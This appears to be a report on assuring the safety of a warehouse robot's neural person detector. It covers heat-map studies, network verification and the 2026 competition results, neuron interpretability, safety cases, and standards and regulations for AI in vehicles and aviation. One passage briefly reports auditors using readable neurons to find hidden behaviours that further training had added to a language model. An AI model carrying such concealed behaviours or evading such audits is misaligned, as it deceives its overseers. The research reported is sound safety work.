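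Passing this test shows only that a map depends on the network. Studies of whether maps help people have had mostly disappointing results. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. The clinicians saw predictions either from a reasonably accurate model or from one that the researchers had biased, for instance to favour pneumonia in older patients. Some also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays.

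| Help the clinicians received | Diagnostic accuracy compared with no help (73.0%) |
| --- | --- |
| Accurate model | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

Clinicians did slightly better when the biased model came with heat maps than when they had the model alone, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. If heat maps helped clinicians recognize a bad model, the last row would be close to zero.

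Kim, Meister and colleagues found a similar problem in *HIVE* (2022), which tested four kinds of visual explanation on nearly 1,000 people. The explanations made people trust the network's answers, even wrong ones, and didn't help them tell which were right. A network's developers know more than these participants did, but they have the same difficulty if they don't know what to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on artificial clues in the pictures. The explanations did not reliably reveal a clue that the user didn't already suspect, especially one hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some also pointed to a clue when the network wasn't using it.

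Heat maps therefore seem most useful for suggesting experiments. If several maps are bright over reflective jackets, the robot's engineers can edit the jackets out of 1,000 pictures and count how many more people the detector misses. That count is much better evidence of a problem than the maps.

### Proving what a network can never output

Neural-network verification tries to prove that an output stays within limits for every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has tested. Take a very small network with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and 1:

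$$y = \mathrm{relu}(a-b) + \mathrm{relu}(b-a)$$

A simple method calculates the range of each part separately. Both $a-b$ and $b-a$ lie between −1 and 1, so each relu lies between 0 and 1, and $y$ is at most 2. This bound is correct but too high, because the method treats the two relus as if they could both reach 1 at once, when one of them is always zero.

Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If $a \ge b$, the second part is zero and $y = a-b$, which is at most 1. If $a < b$, the first part is zero and $y = b-a$, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the true maximum is 1.

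The number of cases can double with each ReLU whose input may be positive or negative. A network with 300 such ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. Splitting the input range is an alternative that works for a handful of inputs but not for a picture with thousands of pixels.

The best tools delay splitting by using straight lines as bounds. For $z$ between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ never rises above the line $(z+1)/2$. Using this line for both parts gives

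$$y \le \frac{a-b+1}{2} + \frac{b-a+1}{2} = 1$$

The inputs cancel out, and the method finds the true maximum without splitting. In deeper networks, the lines make the bounds somewhat loose at each layer, so the tools still have to split some ReLUs. They stop working on a case as soon as its bounds are tight enough to prove the property.

### The 2026 verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reports the 2026 results of an annual competition that compares these tools on standard problems. The main track had 3,373 problems, on networks with from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples (inputs that break the property). Almost a third of the problems concerned two sentence classifiers with only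 about 4,000 parameters. Without those problems, α,β-CROWN solved 91%.

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the problem sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition (MetaRoom) | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
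| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard the problems are to solve. The tool solved every problem for the largest network, though some of these allowed only a single pixel to change. It left many unsolved for vision transformers that had less than a thousandth as many parameters but contained more complicated operations than ReLU.

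Tools for proving properties of neural networks have become much faster at checking ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Its 45 networks each have 300 neurons and take five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. They advise the pilot whether to turn. One required property is that a network must never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Some proofs of such properties originally took days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu verification problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

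Image networks are hard to verify even when engineers train them for it. In one test of such a network, which classified small photographs, the property to prove was that its answer stays correct when every colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. The network classified 83.5% of the original pictures correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN proved the property for 66.0%. It reached the time limit of 1,000 seconds per picture on 6.6%. A wider version of the network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the proved share fell to 60.3% and the timeouts rose to 14.3%.

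The tools can also be wrong. The organisers rarely know the right answer in advance, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. The fourth-placed tool had 94 results counted as incorrect, and the winner had one, on a set of problems designed to hide counterexamples. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none. Its developers built it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. In the longer term, the organisers want the tools to output proofs that can be checked separately.

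Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but chips round their results, and two programs running the same network can give slightly different outputs. The organisers used to accept counterexamples that violated the conditions by a tiny margin, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. They now require inputs that satisfy the conditions exactly, and run them with one fixed version of the software. They treat output discrepancies of up to 0.0001 as a separate category.

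The conversion error matters more for a device. Suppose engineers prove that the "person" score always exceeds the "no person" score by at least 0.001, but conversion can change each score by up to 0.005. The scores could move up to 0.01 closer together, so the proof doesn't cover the copy on the chip. The engineers would have to prove a margin of more than 0.01, or verify the converted network directly.

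### Why "detects every person" is hard to prove

A verification tool needs a mathematical description of the allowed inputs. For ACAS Xu, engineers can write one as ranges of distance, angle and speed. For the robot's detector, the property would be

$$\text{for every picture } x \in P,\ \text{the detector marks every person in } x$$

where $P$ is the set of all pictures of people the robot could ever take. Nobody can write down $P$. A rule that decides whether an arbitrary picture belongs to it would already be a perfect person detector.

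Researchers therefore start from a picture whose contents they know and prove something about how the algorithm responds to small changes in it. The competition's object-detection problems use a simplified version of the YOLO detector and pictures of 52 × 52 pixels. The task is to prove that at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object when the pixels change slightly. The winner proved this for 66 of 72 problems. Each proof covers only the chosen picture and slightly changed versions of it, so it doesn't apply to a picture of a different worker in the next aisle.

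The changes are often very small. MetaRoom allows the camera to move by about a hundredth of a millimetre, or turn by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. The warehouse robot moves 15 cm between pictures, about 15,000 times as far.

Another set of problems describes the inputs with a second neural network, which generates pictures of a car at a chosen distance. The tool then checks whether the estimated distance stays close to the chosen one over a small range of distances and surroundings. This replaces thousands of pixels with five numbers and covers more meaningful changes. But the proof applies only to pictures the generator can produce, and nobody has proved that it can produce every real picture.

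Proof is more useful for the robot's other components. If a small network chose the robot's speed from its current speed and its distance to an obstacle, engineers could try to prove that the network never chooses a speed too high for the robot to stop before the obstacle. The competition includes several control problems of this type, some of which cover every state within stated limits. The robot would still need its sensors to measure the distance correctly.

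### Reading single neurons

Some researchers try to understand a network by working out what each neuron does. For years, most thought this was hopeless for large models because a single neuron often responded to several apparently unrelated things. Two groups challenged that view in late 2026, but their main measurements concern language models, not the detectors in robots.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. About 90% of these outputs have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The essay argues that many jobs that seem unrelated are extensions of one another. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the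 phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

These percentages depend on how broadly one defines a single job and whether weak responses count. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model, GPT-2 XL, but thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that 1.7% and 90% aren't comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata re-examined a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons and estimated that about 70% had one main meaning. The tools and the standard of judgement had also changed, so the difference between 1.7% and 70% doesn't measure a change in the model's clarity.

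Anthropic's Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, measured what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower test than Cammarata's, because a neuron that does unrelated jobs at different times can pass it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describe one such neuron, which is for Colorado but is occasionally used for "tornado".

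According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning and doesn't change the overall picture. Nanda also told reporters that it will be hard to guarantee a complete account, because a neuron with a harmless meaning could take part in something harmful when combined with another. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons make about 47 billion pairs. Shone and Dunlap's results support part of this objection, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

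Readable neurons can be useful even when engineers don't fully understand the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained for the task. They also helped auditors find hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding how models work, and now concentrates more on safety problems it can help with within 18 months.

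The closest evidence for the robot's detector comes from Cammarata's work on InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary design improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. If this holds for detectors, engineers might find a neuron that responds to crouching people and check whether it still responds in dim light, but this wouldn't show that the detector finds every crouching person.

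### Models built to be understood

Engineers can also choose a model they can read from the start, sometimes without losing accuracy. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Their model adds up separate contributions from each fact about the patient and from some pairs of facts, and doctors can view each contribution as a graph. It scored 0.86 on a standard measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and is harder to read, scored 0.85.

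The graphs also exposed a dangerous error. The model had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, but only because hospitals gave them more intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed some of them. The doctors could see the mistake and remove it. A neural network trained on the same records could have learned the same rule without anyone noticing.

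Pictures are harder, because a single pixel has no meaning that a person could check. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to identify named features, such as a bird's wing colour, and to base the final answer only on those. Their best version identified about 80% of birds correctly, compared with about 82% for an ordinary network. For grading arthritis in knee X-rays, it was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network. However, people have to label these features in the training pictures, which adds to the cost.

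Chen, Li and colleagues took another approach in *This Looks Like That* (2019). Their network compares parts of a new picture with stored parts of training pictures, and it can show the matches behind its answer, such as a similar beak. On bird pictures, it was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks. But when Kim, Meister and colleagues tested this design, people's judgments of which parts were similar often differed from the network's. An engineer can see which parts the network matched, but may still not understand why it matched them.

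None of these studies tested a person detector under a robot's time limits. For simpler tasks, a readable model may be enough, such as the Furuta pendulum's safe controller, which uses four fixed numbers.

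## What evidence do safety standards and regulators ask for?

Before the warehouse robot goes on sale, its maker has to persuade customers, certifiers and sometimes a regulator that it is safe enough. Makers usually do this with a safety case, which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, based on evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to sell.

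ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, requires a safety case, as MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) notes. A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the reasoning that connects them. For instance, a developer might claim that a robot stops before it touches a person, and offer 10,000 hours of driving without a collision as evidence. The developer must then explain why those hours support the claim, for example because the robot drove among people and ran the same software that customers will get.

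### A safety case for the warehouse robot

Suppose the maker's main claim is that the robot hits a person at most once in 10 million hours. Several narrower claims have to hold for that to be true.

| Claim | Rests mainly on | Weak point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A crash or delay in the detector's software can't disable the brakes | Partitioning | The partitions share memory bandwidth, and tests may not find the worst case |
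| The chip notices its own dangerous faults in time | Monitoring of the hardware | The list of possible faults may be incomplete |
| The checker stops the robot if the detector misses someone | A simple checker with a geometric proof | The proof assumes that obstacles stand still and reflect the lidar's beams |
| The detector and the checker rarely miss the same person | Simulation and recorded trips | Joint misses are too rare to count, and the simulator may never produce them |
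| The robot notices when it leaves its operating domain | Monitoring of the inputs | Monitors miss many errors and reject many good results |
| Engineers can find the cause of an accident and correct it | Visibility into the algorithm | Logs show what the detector did, but not why |

Visibility carries the least weight, because logs and heat maps mostly help engineers after something has gone wrong.

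The claim about joint misses is the weakest. Suppose a person steps into the robot's path once every 10 hours, and the detector and the checker each miss one such person in 1,000. If they miss people independently, the collision rate is

$$0.1 \times 0.001 \times 0.001 = 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}$$

which just meets the target. But if dust on both sensors means that the checker misses a tenth of the people the detector missed, the rate is $10^{-5}$, a hundred times too high.

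The maker can test the detector alone fairly easily. By the $3/n$ rule, 3,000 encounters without a miss would support a miss rate of one in 1,000. To show the same rate for the checker when the detector fails, the maker must test it on 3,000 people the detector has missed. Finding them takes 3 million encounters, or 30 million hours of normal operation, which is as long as it takes to test the whole robot against the target.

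Splitting the main claim into parts therefore saves testing only if the maker has another reason to believe that the parts fail independently. The checker's geometric proof is such a reason, but the maker then needs to know how often people break the proof's assumptions by walking towards the robot, which it can at least measure in real warehouses.

A safety case can also be long, detailed and wrong, because its writers want to reach a particular conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger and that people had treated it as a paperwork exercise.

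### Which standard covers which problem

IEC 61508 covers both random and systematic malfunctions in electronic safety functions, and ISO 26262 adapts it to cars. Scholz and colleagues explain that ISO 26262 sets numerical limits on hardware failure rates but not on software failure rates. For software, it prescribes methods such as coding rules and fault injection, and more of them at higher integrity levels.

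ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a car works as built but doesn't perform well enough. Engineers look for triggering conditions, which are situations that expose a weakness, such as a pedestrian in a dark jacket on an unlit road. The manufacturer sets acceptance criteria, such as a maximum collision rate, and has to justify them. The standard doesn't assign ASIL grades to these weaknesses.

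ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI in cars. It covers how to manage training data, test a model's robustness, monitor it in use and build the safety argument. The maker still has to decide how accurate the model must be. Scholz and colleagues also complain that companies duplicate work or apply the three car standards inconsistently because there is little guidance on combining them.

None of these car standards applies directly to a warehouse robot, although its maker can borrow from them. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) is not limited to cars. It covers AI that is part of a safety function, such as a detector that triggers the robot's emergency brake; conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, such as a lidar checker that overrules the detector; and AI that engineers use to design safety functions, such as a coding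 assistant that helps write the checker.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it informs makers but doesn't bind them. In *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, the certification company Nemko calls the report a foundation for the planned TS 22440, which will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the guidance, like TR 5469, will cover both AI inside a safety function and conventional functions that guard AI.

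| Document | Status | What it leaves to the maker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IEC 61508 | Second edition 2010, under revision | Finding the hazards and working out the SIL each function needs |
| ISO 26262 | Second edition 2018, under revision | The same for cars, with ASIL grades |
| ISO 21448 | Published 2022 | Setting the acceptance criteria |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | Deciding how accurate the model must be |
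| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published January 2024 | Whether to follow it at all |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development; comments on a draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, as ISO/IEC lists | Not yet settled |

For now, a maker has an easier task if a conventional checker provides the safety function, because assessors already know how to apply IEC 61508 to it. A maker who relies on the learned detector to trigger the brake can draw on guidance, but there is no finished set of requirements for machines in general.

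### Why a chip's rating says nothing about its model

Scholz and colleagues describe a motor-control network that runs on an Infineon chip that complies with ASIL D, the highest automotive safety grade. At that grade, the usual target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours. Assessors count the chip's possible faults, check what share its built-in tests detect, and examine how carefully engineers designed it. They don't assess the network's weights, which may not exist when the chip goes on sale.

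Suppose the warehouse robot has a chip that just meets this target. The robot passes 20 people an hour, and its detector completely misses one person in 10,000. That is one missed person every 500 hours, so misses are 200,000 times as common as dangerous chip failures. A chip ten times as reliable would not noticeably reduce the combined rate of misses and chip failures.

The rating still matters, because the checker and the brakes need working hardware to catch the detector's misses.

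### Aviation: EASA's proposals

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for AI. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, to bring the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply these specifications to each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its third concept paper on AI, open for comment until 12 August. The draft extends earlier guidance to advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent.

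A paper by EASA (2026) for a September conference of aviation authorities sets out the evidence the agency expects. Makers have to describe what the system is for and where it may operate, show that their training data are representative, and test normal, abnormal and extreme conditions. The amount of evidence depends on the risk and on how heavily people rely on the system. For example, an AI office tool used by an approved aviation company may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output, which is the same reasoning that underlies runtime assurance.

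The paper says that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations, but it gives no failure rates for AI. For large airliners, the existing expectation is that a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

### Driving: the UN and EU rules

The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible test tools, continuous monitoring after sale and a data recorder in each vehicle. The system must also drive at least as well as a competent human. In March, Japan's representative, who co-chairs the informal working group on automated driving, told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according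 to the session report in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

The rules come in two versions. Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The legal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives those countries six months from 30 July to object, so the regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month. It will fail if more than a fifth of those countries object. The other version is a technical regulation for a separate group of countries that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country then starts its own process to adopt all or part of it, and can decline.

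Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have each maker explain how it defines a competent driver, using data on real drivers, a description of good driving, or both. The guidance does not favor any approach, so two companies could meet the same requirement with different benchmarks.

The EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex in 2022, are more exact. For instance, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must not hit a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is at least

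$$t = \frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here $v$ is the difference in speed, $\beta$ is the braking rate (6 m/s²), $\rho$ is the reaction time (0.1 seconds) and $\tau$ is the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 seconds). At a difference of 60 km/h, $t$ is 1.64 seconds. Swami's overloaded processor sometimes took 165 ms to classify one image, which is longer than the 100 ms allowed for the car to react.

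The authority also spot-checks whether the maker has built what the safety case describes, but the maker remains responsible for the vehicle's safety throughout its life.

The EU rules require a car to record events such as emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions, failures and controlled stops, with the time, position and software version. They recommend enough storage for 2,500 entries, or about six months of use. The required data don't include camera images, so engineers couldn't use them to rerun the network on its original input. A car that narrowly misses a pedestrian it never detected may record nothing.

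Regulators are looking for warning signs that appear before crashes. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises tests of such measures that the European Commission presented in October 2026, using recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time to collision scored 0.832. However, the recordings come from human drivers, and a car can't measure the distance to an obstacle it hasn't detected.

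The same documents show how unsettled the UN rules are. The UK pointed out that there are no instructions for assessing some of the requirements in Regulation 185. The Netherlands proposed auditing how a company manages its AI, partly so that each model update would not need a new approval. The pre-approved change plans for medical devices have a similar aim.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which applies across industries, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law requires an outside body to assess. A person detector that triggers a robot's brakes could qualify. The Act also lists other high-risk uses. Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Commission accepted comments until 23 June on draft guidance that gives examples of how to classify systems.

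The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check their training data, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. They must test the system against thresholds set in advance and state its accuracy in the instructions. But the Act gives no thresholds, so the robot's maker would have to choose and defend them. The duties for AI in regulated products were due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028.

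For aircraft and cars, the Act works mainly through the rules of each industry, which is why EASA is writing its own specifications.

| | EASA's proposals | UN driving rules | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure rate | No figure for AI; existing safety levels still apply | At least as safe as a competent and careful driver | The maker sets thresholds and states the accuracy |
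| Simulated evidence | Part of validation, which must cover extreme conditions | Accepted if the maker shows that the simulator is credible | No specific rule |
| Monitoring in use | The maker explains how it will detect drift and incidents | Continuous monitoring and reporting | A monitoring plan and reports of serious incidents |
| Records | Data, test results and a history of versions | A data recorder in the vehicle | Automatic logs |
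| Explanation | Enough for the user and the level of risk | Still under discussion for single-model systems | Users must be able to interpret the output |

Expectations differ most on how explainable a system's decisions must be. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European pilots' association ECA calls "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. Applied strictly, that would exclude almost every current image network. EASA asks only for explanations that suit the situation. At the UN, Japan has raised concerns about driving systems in which one model handles everything from perception to decisions, because investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. Japan proposes first discussing whether such systems need their own rules.

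### Can anyone show a failure rate for a learned component?

In a footnote, the EU's approval rules suggest a target of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation. The figure is indicative, and makers may use another measure if they show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. Supporting the figure by testing alone would take 30 million hours without a death. Waymo's fleet has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. At an assumed average of 20 mph, that is about 10 million hours, a third of the hours needed even if nobody had died. The software also changed repeatedly during that driving.

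Some engineers object to assigning any failure rate to software, because a fixed detector gives the same answer to the same picture every time, whereas a transistor wears out at random. ISO 26262 sets no failure rates for software for the same reason.

The objection is correct about the network but not about the robot, because the robot encounters an unpredictable mix of images in the warehouse. A detector therefore has a failure rate, but that rate is specific to its operating domain.

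A more serious objection is that nobody can measure the very low failure rates that safety requires. Butler and Finelli argued this about conventional software, and it applies at least as strongly to a learned component, which has no complete specification to check against. Supporters of numerical targets reply that without a target, nobody can say how much testing is enough, and a well-written safety case could justify almost anything. They can also point out that engineers don't rely on testing alone, because good design gives them some confidence before the first test.

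How much that confidence helps depends on what the engineers are worried about. Suppose they are 90% sure that the robot meets its target of one collision in 10 million hours. They give the remaining 10% to a hidden flaw that would cause one collision in 10,000 hours. After 50,000 hours without a collision, the probability of the flaw falls to

$$\frac{0.1\,e^{-5}}{0.1\,e^{-5} + 0.9\,e^{-0.005}} \approx 0.08\%$$

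But if the flaw would cause one collision in a million hours, the same test lowers the probability that the flaw exists only from 10% to 9.6%. Testing can rule out a very bad design, but it can hardly distinguish a robot that meets the target from one that is ten times worse. To tell those two apart, the maker has to rely on the argument about the checker and its assumptions.

Numbers are still useful for failure rates that tests can measure. The maker could report, for example, that version 4 of the detector detected all 3,000 people who came into its view in well-lit aisles, and so probably misses fewer than one in 1,000 there. Confirming the target for the whole robot would take a fleet of 1,000 robots, each working 20 hours a day, just over four years without a collision. The count would restart with each new version of the model unless the maker could show that it was no worse than the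 last.
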